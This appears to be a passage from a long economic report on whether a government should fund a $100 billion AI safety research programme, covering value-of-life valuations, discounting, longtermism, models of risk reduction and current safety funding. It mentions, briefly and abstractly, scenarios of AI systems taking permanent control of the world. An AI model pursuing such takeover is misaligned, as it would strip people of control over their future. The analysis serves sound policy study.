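In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the value of a statistical life (VSL) to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They ask whether the United States should spend up to $400 billion over a decade on a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

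| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | The authors' judgement | 0.1 percentage points |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
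| Cost | | Less than $400 billion |

The fraction 5/9 comes from dividing 5 billion deaths by a world population of just under 9 billion, assuming Americans face the same risk as everyone else. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time. Discounting reduces the value of benefits that arrive later, because people prefer to have things sooner and could have invested the money in the meantime. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit arrives after ten years, which makes the spending look less worthwhile.

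They also use the highest official discount rate, 7 percent. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced the official rates of 7 and 3 percent with a single rate of 2 percent, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the monitoring group EDGI. The White House budget office withdrew that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. At 3 percent, the benefits would be worth about $945 billion instead of $646 billion.

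Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, which raises the benefit to about $3.2 trillion, or eight times the cost. If the government also uses the department's main VSL at the time, $11.8 million, and discounts at 3 percent, the benefit is $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. None of these figures includes the value of saving foreigners' lives or preventing smaller disasters.

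The result depends heavily on the size of the reduction, and Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate only briefly. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in all the ways people are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They consider this threshold easy to meet. They estimate the total risk at about 1.85 percent a decade, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove roughly a twentieth of it, which sounds modest for $400 billion. A reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which sounds ambitious. On the cautious assumptions the package breaks even at 0.062 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were 0.05 points.

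The package also contains very little AI research. Its listed costs total $319.6 billion, including about $176 billion for biological defence and $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, or 3 percent. Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would be worth their cost even if they only prevented pandemics like COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if its AI spending did nothing. This doesn't weaken their case for spending on catastrophes in general, but that case gives little direct support to a programme that spends ten times as much on AI alone.

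### The break-even for $100 billion

If an AI catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3,400 trillion, valuing each life at $10 million. Dividing the programme's $100 billion cost by that loss gives a break-even risk reduction of about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. To break even, the programme has to save 10,000 American lives in expectation, about a quarter of the number lost on the roads every year.

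The loss is more than five times Posner's $600 trillion, even though it leaves out 96 percent of humanity, because the price of each life is much higher. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of attempts to stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, objects to Posner valuing lives at less when the risk is tiny. At $5 million a life, Posner's 6 billion deaths would come to $30,000 trillion, which is 50 times his figure even without his allowance for future lives. The objection seems right for small risks, since agencies assume that avoiding half the risk is worth half the money.

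The figure of 0.003 points depends on some generous assumptions. Greenblatt expects about half of people to die in the average takeover, which doubles the break-even figure. A sceptical finance ministry might also use Shulman and Thornley's $7 million a life, discount over ten years at 7 percent, and count only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80 percent of the years of American life saved would go to people who were alive in 2025.

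| Assumptions | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
| All Americans die, $10 million a life, no discounting | 0.003 points |
| Half die, $10 million a life, no discounting | 0.006 points |
| Half die, $7 million a life, 7% discounting for ten years | 0.017 points |
| As above, with only 80% of the benefit counted | 0.021 points |

The strictest test requires seven times as much risk reduction as the easiest, but it is still not very demanding. To pass it, a programme would have to remove one part in 1,700 of a 35 percent risk, or about one part in 100 of a 2 percent risk.

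Discounting matters much more if the catastrophe is a long way off. A rate of 7 percent halves the benefit over ten years. If the research prevented a catastrophe in 2100, the same rate would divide the benefit by about 150 and raise the break-even in the top row from 0.003 to 0.44 points. At 2 percent, the break-even would be only 0.013 points. Income growth would offset part of this effect, because the health department assumes that the VSL rises in step with real income, typically by 1 to 2 percent a year. A government can mostly ignore the dispute over rates if its advisers expect the danger in the 2030s, but not if they expect it late in the century.

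A country with a tenth of America's population would need ten times the risk reduction to justify the same programme by the benefit to its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs more than it is worth to the United States alone, but a group of countries that split the bill would all gain.

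### Why the price does not scale up

Multiplying a 35 percent risk by $10 million gives $3.5 million a person, about 41 times yearly output per head. No population could pay that, so this figure cannot be what people would be willing to pay to remove the risk. Even a 1 percent risk comes to $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head.

The problem comes from applying a constant value of a statistical life (VSL) to large risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk can presumably find another $1,000 for the next 1 in 10,000, but they will run out of money long before they have paid to avoid a 35 percent risk. The Department of Transportation warns its analysts that a constant VSL "is not appropriate" once the yearly payment becomes a substantial part of yearly income.

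A rough calculation with Jones's figures shows how much the line bends. He values a typical American's remaining life, for a danger ten years away, at about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 1 percent risk is then worth 1.2 years of consumption, or 12 percent a year for ten years. But each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. On the formula Jones uses, giving up a share s of consumption for a year costs a person as much wellbeing as s/(1 − s) years of consumption would be worth at the original price. The most that person would pay is therefore

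s/(1 − s) = (risk removed × 120) ÷ 10

For a 1 percent risk, this gives 11 percent of consumption a year, close to the straight-line answer of 12 percent. For a 35 percent risk, it gives 81 percent, while the straight-line answer is an impossible 420 percent. The person would pay about seven and a half times as much to remove a risk 35 times as large.

The figures depend on the formula, and few people have tested whether it suits this kind of decision. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also avoid scaling up the value of a statistical life. They compare human welfare over time with and without the risk and ask what a benevolent planner would give up for safety. They point out that the usual formula uses people's dislike of uneven consumption over time to measure humanity's willingness to risk extinction, though it is not obvious that the two are related.

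This problem affects the value of eliminating the risk far more than the case for the $100 billion programme. The programme would cost each American about $294 in total, or $29 a year, and in the simplest case it would break even if it reduced the risk by 1 in 34,000. That is a smaller change than the 1 in 10,000 in the standard VSL example. The VSL would be unsuitable for evaluating a plan to cut the risk by ten percentage points at a cost of trillions of dollars a year.

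The wage studies looked at workers who would almost certainly survive the year, so they are a weaker guide to what people would pay for a small reduction in a large risk. A person with a one in three chance of dying has less use for savings and might spend more freely on safety. But *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, because they are better off consuming before it happens. Impatient people put less value on the later years that prevention would give them.

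Extinction also differs from many separate deaths. A worker who dies in an accident usually leaves relatives and colleagues who carry on, and according to *The Paradox of Doom* people can partly make up for the risk of their own deaths by having children. Nobody can do that if everyone dies, so a price taken from dangerous jobs probably understates the loss. It also covers only deaths. If AI systems permanently took control of the world and spared everyone, the estimated loss would be zero, though many people would pay a good deal to prevent such a takeover.

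### Counting future generations

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only the deaths count, extinction is about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought it many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have used this idea to argue that preventing existential catastrophe should be one of humanity's highest priorities. Their view is a form of longtermism, which holds that our effect on the far future is one of the main moral concerns today. The best-known version of the argument is that the future could contain an enormous number of people, that their lives would probably be good, and that a future with more good lives is better.

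*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an early paper on accelerator risks, supposes that 10 billion people could live on Earth in each century for the next billion years. Destroying the planet would then eliminate about 10¹⁷ future lives, 10 million times as many as are alive at once. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth 10²⁴ dollars. If the United States spent its whole yearly output of about $31 trillion on a measure that lowered the risk by one in 32 billion, the expected benefit would match the cost.

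Shulman and Thornley object that acting on an argument with this result would place too heavy a burden on people alive today. In principle, a government that followed it would pay researchers to abandon any technology that carried even a very small risk. It would build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for them. Voters would not accept this, so a democratic government cannot use the argument to set its budget.

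Ord has replied that caring about future people does not commit anyone to such sacrifices. Most people think that everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but they do not conclude that a government may take nearly everything from its citizens to help foreigners. The same limit applies to helping future people. Other reasons to prevent extinction, such as a sense of duty to the generations who handed civilisation down, do not depend on adding up future lives. Ord's proposals are fairly modest. He suggests that the world spend at least a hundred times as much as it does now on reducing existential risks, and perhaps 1 percent of its output eventually.

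Ord seems right that longtermists can consistently accept limits. Shulman and Thornley could reply that a ministry cannot use these softer arguments to work out how much risk a measure must remove, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. Anyone drawing up a budget needs such a figure, and the value of a statistical life supplies one.

Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide how much to add for the future. Economists can measure what people would pay to uphold their moral commitments, just as they measure what people would pay for their own safety. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which over ten years would cover about a sixth of the $100 billion programme. But people's answers might be unstable. In a survey they cite, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent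 when researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

Ordinary discounting would give future generations almost no value. At 2 percent a year, a life saved in 500 years counts for one twenty-thousandth of a life saved today. Longtermists generally reject this, arguing that a person's suffering matters just as much whenever it happens. But they still have to allow for the chance that humanity will not exist in 500 years, which acts much like a discount rate.

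### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad builds an argument on that chance. *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent a century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 percent a century.

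Suppose that research removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does not affect later ones. It raises the chance of survival by f × r. Surviving the century is worth v/r, which is this century plus the expected value of those after it. The value of the research is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The value of eliminating this century's risk does not depend on how high that risk is. It is at most one extra century of human life, because without further efforts humanity would soon succumb to something else. The result is even less welcome to pessimists when the reduction is measured in percentage points, because each point removed is worth less when the risk is higher. If the risk is 2 percent a century, each point is worth half a century of human life. At 35 percent, it is worth about a thirty-fifth of a century.

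Thorstad shows that more hopeful assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. In the simple model, removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth a tenth of the present century's value. The same reduction is worth half the present century's value if each century is better than the last by a constant amount, and 4.5 times the present century's value if value grows with the square of time. Even research that removed a tenth of the risk in every future century would be worth only five ninths of the present century's value in the simple model.

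Longtermists can avoid this conclusion if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, which is called the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk were 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, surviving this century would be worth 1,000 centuries. Each percentage point of risk removed this century would then be worth ten centuries instead of a twentieth of a century. Thorstad does not think there is good evidence that the risk will fall this way.

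The idea is more plausible for AI than for most dangers. People may have to solve the problem of controlling systems more capable than themselves only once, and those systems could then help keep the world safe. But the problem could return with each new generation of systems, and AI would do nothing to stop a government from misusing it.

Uncertainty about the long-run risk also strengthens the longtermist case. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1 percent a year may be at least ten times too high. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, and at 0.01 percent, about 10,000. Someone who finds both rates equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year. That risk is much closer to the lower estimate because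 most of the expected future comes from the case where the lower estimate is right.

Thorstad's argument is a good reason to doubt that reducing AI risk has astronomical value, but it does not show that the value is small. Even the simple model allows for a value of up to a century of human life, and the argument does not reduce the value of the people now living.

### If only existing people count

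Some people think future generations should not enter the calculation at all, because people who never exist do not miss anything. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people alive when it happens, and preventing the birth of trillions of others adds nothing. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* acknowledges that the loss of future generations raises an awkward question, "a cost to whom?", but still favours counting them.

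The case for the $100 billion programme does not depend on counting those others. The strictest row of the break-even table leaves them out and requires a reduction of only 0.021 points. Shulman and Thornley's package also passes, with $517 billion of benefits to Americans alive today. Jones's main argument for large spending also gives no weight to future generations.

Some longtermist conclusions depend on counting future people. If only existing people count, there is little reason to build refuges where a few thousand survivors could restart civilisation, or to treat extinction as much worse than a disaster that kills 99 percent of humanity. Nuclear war also becomes more important compared with AI. Ord puts the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 percent over a century but the risk that it causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent, so most of the harm it threatens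 is to people alive at the time.

A government that counts only existing people must also consider when the catastrophe would happen. The 80 percent share applies to a disaster in 2035. Few of today's adults will be alive in 2100 whatever happens with AI, so preventing a takeover then would do almost nothing for them. If the advisers' 35 percent covers the whole period to 2100, they should tell ministers how much of it falls in the next two or three decades.

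## Estimating how much research lowers the risk

On the strictest valuation of the loss, the $100 billion programme pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.021 percentage points. Nobody can measure whether it would, because no AI catastrophe has happened and so there is no record of which precautions prevent one. If none has happened by the time the money runs out, the government still will not know whether the research prevented one or none would have happened anyway. Jones makes his case for heavy spending conditional on how effective the spending would be, and estimating that effectiveness is the weakest step in the argument. It requires a guess about the difference between two futures, only one of which will happen, while estimating the risk requires a guess about just one.

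NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that the effect of research on the risk can't be measured with a randomised trial, as it would be in medicine, because nobody can create several worlds and try a different policy in each. Evaluators can sometimes measure an earlier step instead. For example, a charity that trains AI safety researchers could compare the quality of later work by applicants who narrowly won a place and applicants who narrowly missed one. A good result would show that the training produces researchers, but not that more researchers make a catastrophe less likely, which is what a finance ministry needs to know.

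### Two models of risk reduction

Analysts rely on assumptions about how much a given amount of research lowers the probability of catastrophe. The simplest assumption is that it removes a fixed share of the risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for biosecurity. Research would then reduce the probability by the most percentage points when catastrophe was nearly certain.

That is hard to believe of AI if the risk is high because precautions do little, as in the fireworks warehouse. We could instead assume that research shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by a fixed amount. The odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 35 percent risk has odds of 0.35 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.54. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one,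 so going from 98 to 99 percent is a much larger change on it than going from 50 to 51.

If a programme lowers the log-odds by a small amount d, a probability p falls by approximately

d × p(1 − p)

The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 percent and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100 percent. The table shows the effect of a shift of 0.1, which cuts the odds by nearly a tenth. For comparison, it also shows the effect of removing a fixed 6.4 percent of the risk, chosen so that the two models agree when the risk is 35 percent.

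| Risk without the programme | Points removed, fixed share of 6.4% | Points removed, log-odds shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 35% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.1 | 0.5 |

The log-odds model fits a simple account of how research reduces risk. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe if its alignment research is good enough by the time it matters, but nobody knows how good it has to be. Extra research raises the quality a little, and it changes the outcome only if the required standard lies between the old quality and the new. That is unlikely if catastrophe is almost certain, because the standard is probably far out of reach, or if catastrophe is very unlikely, because existing work has probably met the standard already. Extra research is most likely to change the outcome when the risk is moderate, much as an extra week of campaigning matters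 most in a close election.

Pessimists recognise the problem. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes Yudkowsky as writing that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Under the model, people can also agree on how much a discovery changes the odds of catastrophe and still disagree about its value. If a breakthrough halves those odds, an optimist's estimate of the risk falls from 20 percent to about 11, while a pessimist's falls from 99 percent to about 98. The optimist therefore thinks the breakthrough removed about nine times as many percentage points of risk as the pessimist does.

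Both models imply that the same work removes many more percentage points from a 35 percent risk than from a 1 percent risk. They differ when catastrophe is nearly certain, where the fixed-share model gives its largest gain and the log-odds model gives less than a quarter of its gain at 35 percent. The case for moderate risk as a good target for research therefore depends on the log-odds model. That model seems more plausible for AI, but no data support it over the other. The figures in the table are only an illustration, since nobody has measured a log-odds shift of 0.1, and a real programme might achieve more than that or nothing.

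The gain also depends on how the advisers arrived at 35 percent. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent, if alignment is easy, or 68 percent, if it is hard. A shift of 0.1 would then remove 0.2 points in the easy case and 2.2 in the hard case. The average is 1.2 points, little more than half of what the same shift removes when the risk is simply 35 percent. In the extreme case, where catastrophe is either certain or impossible and nobody knows which, research would not lower the risk.

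### How small a share would be enough

The simplest break-even calculation requires a risk reduction of 1 in 34,000, which is about one part in 12,000 of a 35 percent risk, or one part in 340 of a 1 percent risk. The strictest requires a reduction of about one part in 1,700 of a 35 percent risk, or one part in 48 of a 1 percent risk. At 35 percent, lowering the log-odds by 0.1 would reduce the risk by more than a hundred times the strictest requirement.

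These low break-even fractions mean that the research does not have to work well to be worth its cost, but evidence is still needed that it would work at all. People have no experience that would help them tell a programme that removes one part in 1,700 of a risk from one that removes none of it, so a minister cannot assume that $100 billion of research would remove that much just because the fraction sounds easy to achieve.

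### What funders, governments and companies spend now

One kind of evidence is how much money the field already has, since the first dollars usually go to the best people and ideas. Funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking or giving grants, gave about $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total, with about $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. The totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another.

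The field was much smaller until recently. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) cites an estimate of just over $100 million worldwide in 2024. Part of the difference probably comes from what people counted, but a single grant can now exceed that sum. Resolution, an alignment research group, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving that was confirmed six weeks after their first conversation (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from the same foundation (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*), and FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments for 2025 from multiple funders (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026).

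Much more funding may follow. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. But that money is for all good causes, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety.

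Government grants for alignment are small by comparison. The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million in total, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Companies and foreign institutions supply part of it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million, and Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes a Canadian contribution that supports four projects. The chip maker NVIDIA has promised British safety researchers $250 million worth of computing capacity over five years, rather than grant payments, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*.

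Spending inside AI companies is harder to measure, so people count publications and staff instead. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* uses an AI model to sort companies' research by subject from the titles, which measures output, not money. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates that the people working on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, eight times the cost of the government's whole programme.

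Any funding total also depends on what counts as safety. OpenAI has committed $1 billion of AI tools, training and technical help to protect essential services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Including that pledge would increase the funders' 2026 total by more than half, though the pledge pays for little or no research on keeping AI systems under control.

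At $10 billion a year, the government would be spending more than five times the $1.8 billion that all the funders in the bulletin expect to give in 2026, but it should not expect five times the results. A rough way to allow for diminishing returns is to assume that every doubling of total spending brings the same gain. Adding $10 billion to $1.8 billion amounts to about 2.7 doublings. Adding it to the $100 million of 2024 would have amounted to 6.7, so the programme would now reduce risk by well under half as much as it would have two years ago. To pass the strictest test now, each doubling would have to reduce the risk by about 0.008 percentage points.

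### What a hundredth of a point costs

Several people have tried to estimate the cost of reducing existential risk, usually per hundredth of a percentage point. NunoSempere, who wrote the article some years before publishing it in July 2026, starts from the whole AI safety community. The calculation has four inputs:

- The community has so far reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points.
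- It has 300 to 10,000 members.
- Each member costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- Their careers in the field have lasted three to seven years on average.

Dividing the total cost by the total reduction gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per hundredth of a percentage point of risk reduced. Using the logarithmic midpoint of each input gives about $60 million. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller and had achieved more than NunoSempere assumed, but that each person cost more.

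The top of the range is nearly 700 times the bottom, and most of that uncertainty comes from the figure of 0.01 to 2 points, which is a guess at the quantity a government wants to find out. Starting from the whole field still helps, because most people find it easier to judge whether thousands of researchers have made a difference than to judge the effect of one.

NunoSempere also reports an example from the research group Rethink Priorities, in which a project costing $8 billion to $20 billion cuts existential risk by 0.6 percent. The article mistakenly converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per hundredth of a percentage point. If the cut is 0.6 percentage points, or 60 hundredths, each hundredth costs between $133 million and $333 million.

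The table compares these estimates with two assumptions from other fields. One applies Millett and Snyder-Beattie's rate, at which $250 billion removes 1 percent of the risk, to a 35 percent AI risk. The other comes from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package.

| Estimate | Cost per hundredth of a point | Points that $100 billion would remove at that price |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, cheapest | $1.8 million | More than the entire risk |
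| Rethink Priorities' example, corrected | $133 million to $333 million | 3 to 7.5 |
| NunoSempere, dearest | $1.25 billion | 0.8 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie's share, at 35% | $7 billion | 0.14 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | $8 billion to $40 billion | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| **Most the government could pay, strictest test** | **$48 billion** | **0.021** |
| **Most the government could pay, simplest test** | **$340 billion** | **0.003** |

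Every estimate passes even the strictest test, though Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure only just does. The estimate with the lowest cost per percentage point is useless for a programme of this size, because it implies that $100 billion would remove more than 500 percentage points of risk. Even if that price was right for the field's early, small budgets, it cannot hold for spending on this scale.

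A reader of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* made the same point about researchers. The calculation assumed the field had a 10 percent chance of averting disaster in the cases where its work mattered, then divided the benefit by the number of researchers. But the chance of success with 500 researchers is probably much more than half the chance with 1,000, so an additional researcher achieves less than the average one. The government needs to know the cost of the next hundredth of a point, but the table mostly gives averages. Even on NunoSempere's highest cost estimate, the programme would still pass the strictest test if its money did nearly 40 times less good than past spending.

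The published figures are also less independent than they look. NunoSempere mentions one researcher who priced many projects from somebody else's gut feeling about the cost of risk reduction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* takes its assumption about effectiveness from Millett and Snyder-Beattie. Errors can go unnoticed for some time. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, reported a forecasting group's probability of AI catastrophe as 0.75 percent when the group's real estimate was 25 percent. A member of the group caught the mistake, which Hazem thinks may have come from using an AI model to find sources.

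Some much higher figures in this literature measure what risk reduction is worth rather than what it costs. Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per hundredth of a percentage point. NunoSempere reads this as the price at which preventing catastrophe would do as much good as the foundation's giving to global health, and illustrates the difference between value and cost with a pair of headphones that might be worth $6,000 to their owner but cost less than $500. The two bottom rows of the table also show what risk reduction is worth to the government, and a ministry that paid anything close to those prices could be wasting most of its money. NunoSempere estimates that even an effort that employed tens of millions of people for decades to remove a catastrophe that was otherwise certain would cost only about $3 billion per hundredth of a point.

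### Ideas and people

Some critics doubt that there is anything useful to spend the money on. A government knows how to order more ships or vaccines, but researchers disagree about which approaches to alignment are promising, and nobody has a method that is known to work for systems much more capable than people. They argue that a large budget should follow a concrete plan, and that no such plan exists for alignment.

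Defenders of spending reply that if an enemy built drones that destroyed every tank sent against them, and the generals could not agree on a defence, the country would try several defences at once rather than cut its military budget. The comparison shows why not knowing what will work is a poor reason to spend nothing, but it does not show that $100 billion is the right sum. Even a small chance of success could be enough to justify the programme. If it had a 99 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 1 percent chance of lowering the risk by 2.2 points, the expected reduction would be 0.022 points, just enough to pass the strictest test.

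Research that fails can still be useful. Resolution says it will use its grant to either make progress towards alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Such evidence could persuade governments to restrict the most dangerous systems. A cost estimate that counts only technical solutions would leave out this benefit.

The shortage of people is a more practical difficulty. In memos for the safety leaders' summit, attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent, not of funding, was holding the field back. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", as one would expect from a funder with more money than projects. Even with $160 million, Resolution aims to employ only 40 to 80 people two years from now, and $52 million of the grant depends partly on whether it can hire them.

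At NunoSempere's cost per person, $10 billion a year would pay for between 67,000 and 143,000 researchers, at least six times the highest estimate of the field's size. No government could find that many good researchers in the first year. But over ten years, a government can relieve the shortage by funding doctoral places and offering salaries that draw people from other work. Resolution pays well above usual academic and non-profit salaries, though it will not match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

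Money can also buy computing power for AI systems to do research. Resolution is investing heavily in automation because it thinks the best systems can now make real progress on alignment theory. If that is right, the number of human researchers will matter less each year. People at the summit disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a strategy or merely a hope. Anyone who does not trust an AI system has reason to check its alignment research carefully. A sensible programme would probably start well below $10 billion a year and grow as it found people and projects worth funding.

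### Work that companies would do anyway

AI companies want products that follow instructions, so they have a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research. Public money that replaced their spending would lower the risk by little or nothing. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that this is a bigger problem for empirical work, which companies are likely to do anyway, than for highly theoretical work, which otherwise might never happen.

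Companies' recent behaviour gives little reason to rely on them for the rest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports, based on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that the largest developers have weakened important safety commitments. Anthropic came first in the index with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades measure companies' conduct more than the amount of research they fund. But Mowshowitz also concludes, from Anthropic's filing for investors, that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

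Economic theory predicts that companies will spend too little on preventing catastrophes. A company that prevents one pays the full cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, since most of the people it saves are neither its customers nor its shareholders. OpenAI itself argues for outside funding on the grounds that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and beneficial for everyone. Still, companies would fund some safety research anyway, which is a good reason to direct public money towards theory and independent testing, and to lower the estimated effect of funding anything a company would willingly pay for.

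### The safety leaders' priorities

The evidence most awkward for the programme comes from people who already believe in the danger. In the organisers' February survey before the summit, 58 attendees chose up to three fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. If everyone had picked three fields at random, each field would have got about 21 percent. The top choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

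The attendees were judging where extra resources would do the most good, given what each field already had. An attendee could consider technical research essential and still leave it out because it had already received most of the money. Attendees who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 tended to favour more resources for preventing misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later tended to favour fewer.

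The balance of funding has shifted since February. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October, political committees that support AI safety had become a major source of money in the American midterm elections. Attendees might therefore rank advocacy lower if the organisers asked them again. Even so, the survey gives reason not to assume that a hundred billion dollars of research would do as much good per dollar as past spending. It provides little evidence about whether the research would break even, because a field can rank tenth out of 14 and still be worth far more than it costs.

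### When safety research adds to the danger

Work meant to make AI safer can also make it more useful, which can speed up the development of dangerous systems. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the technique. It also made chatbots helpful and polite enough to sell, which attracted customers and investors to the whole industry.

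How much harm safety research does depends partly on how AI systems fail. If failures start small and grow, developers can learn from each one, and more safety research helps them do so. If the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover, research that makes a system look safe could do harm by encouraging people to deploy it. *When is AI safety research harmful* treats this as a particular danger if alignment is very hard, since systems that people believe are safe would then probably be unsafe.

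NunoSempere is not sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm. People close to it helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their warnings about AI's power may have attracted others who cared only about profit. One response is to fund work that seems unlikely to speed up AI, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another is that everyone now knows AI is powerful, so further safety research can reveal little.

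Defenders of spending point out that the programme would multiply safety funding several times over while adding very little to the industry's enormous budgets. But an idea that costs little to develop can still speed up the whole industry, as training with human feedback did, so choosing projects carefully is a better protection against this than comparing budgets.

This objection threatens the argument more than the others. If research is merely ineffective, the government loses at most $100 billion, and the huge value at stake makes up for a low chance of success. But if research is harmful, that same value is a reason not to fund it. Suppose the programme would either lower or raise the risk by half a percentage point. If the advisers think it 60 percent likely to help, the expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points, nearly five times the strictest break-even. If they think it 45 percent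 likely to help, the expected risk rises by 0.05 points, or about 170,000 expected American deaths if a catastrophe would kill everyone. The advisers should therefore ask whether each large project would help companies build more powerful systems sooner, and reject those that probably would unless the gain in safety clearly outweighs that harm.

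## Working out how much to spend

A programme can be worth its cost and still be the wrong size. If $100 billion of research would save more than it costs, spending $1 trillion might save even more, or the last $50 billion might add almost nothing. In Jones's model, the best-known way of choosing the amount for AI, people increase safety spending until the next dollar would do them more good as ordinary consumption.

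Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), a Chinese translation of a later article. The model predates this job by more than a year.

### The Covid comparison

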